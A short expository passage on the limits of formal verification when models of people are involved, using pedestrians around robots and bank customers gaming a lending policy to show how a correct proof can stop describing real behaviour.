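Models of people offer fewer such options, because people adapt. Pedestrians, for example, may change how they behave around a robot that always stops for them. Suppose a verifier approves a bank's lending policy using a model of how customers repaid their loans in the past. Once customers learn which details the policy rewards, some will change those details without becoming more likely to repay. The proof would still be correct about the customers in the model, but the model would no longer describe the bank's real customers.
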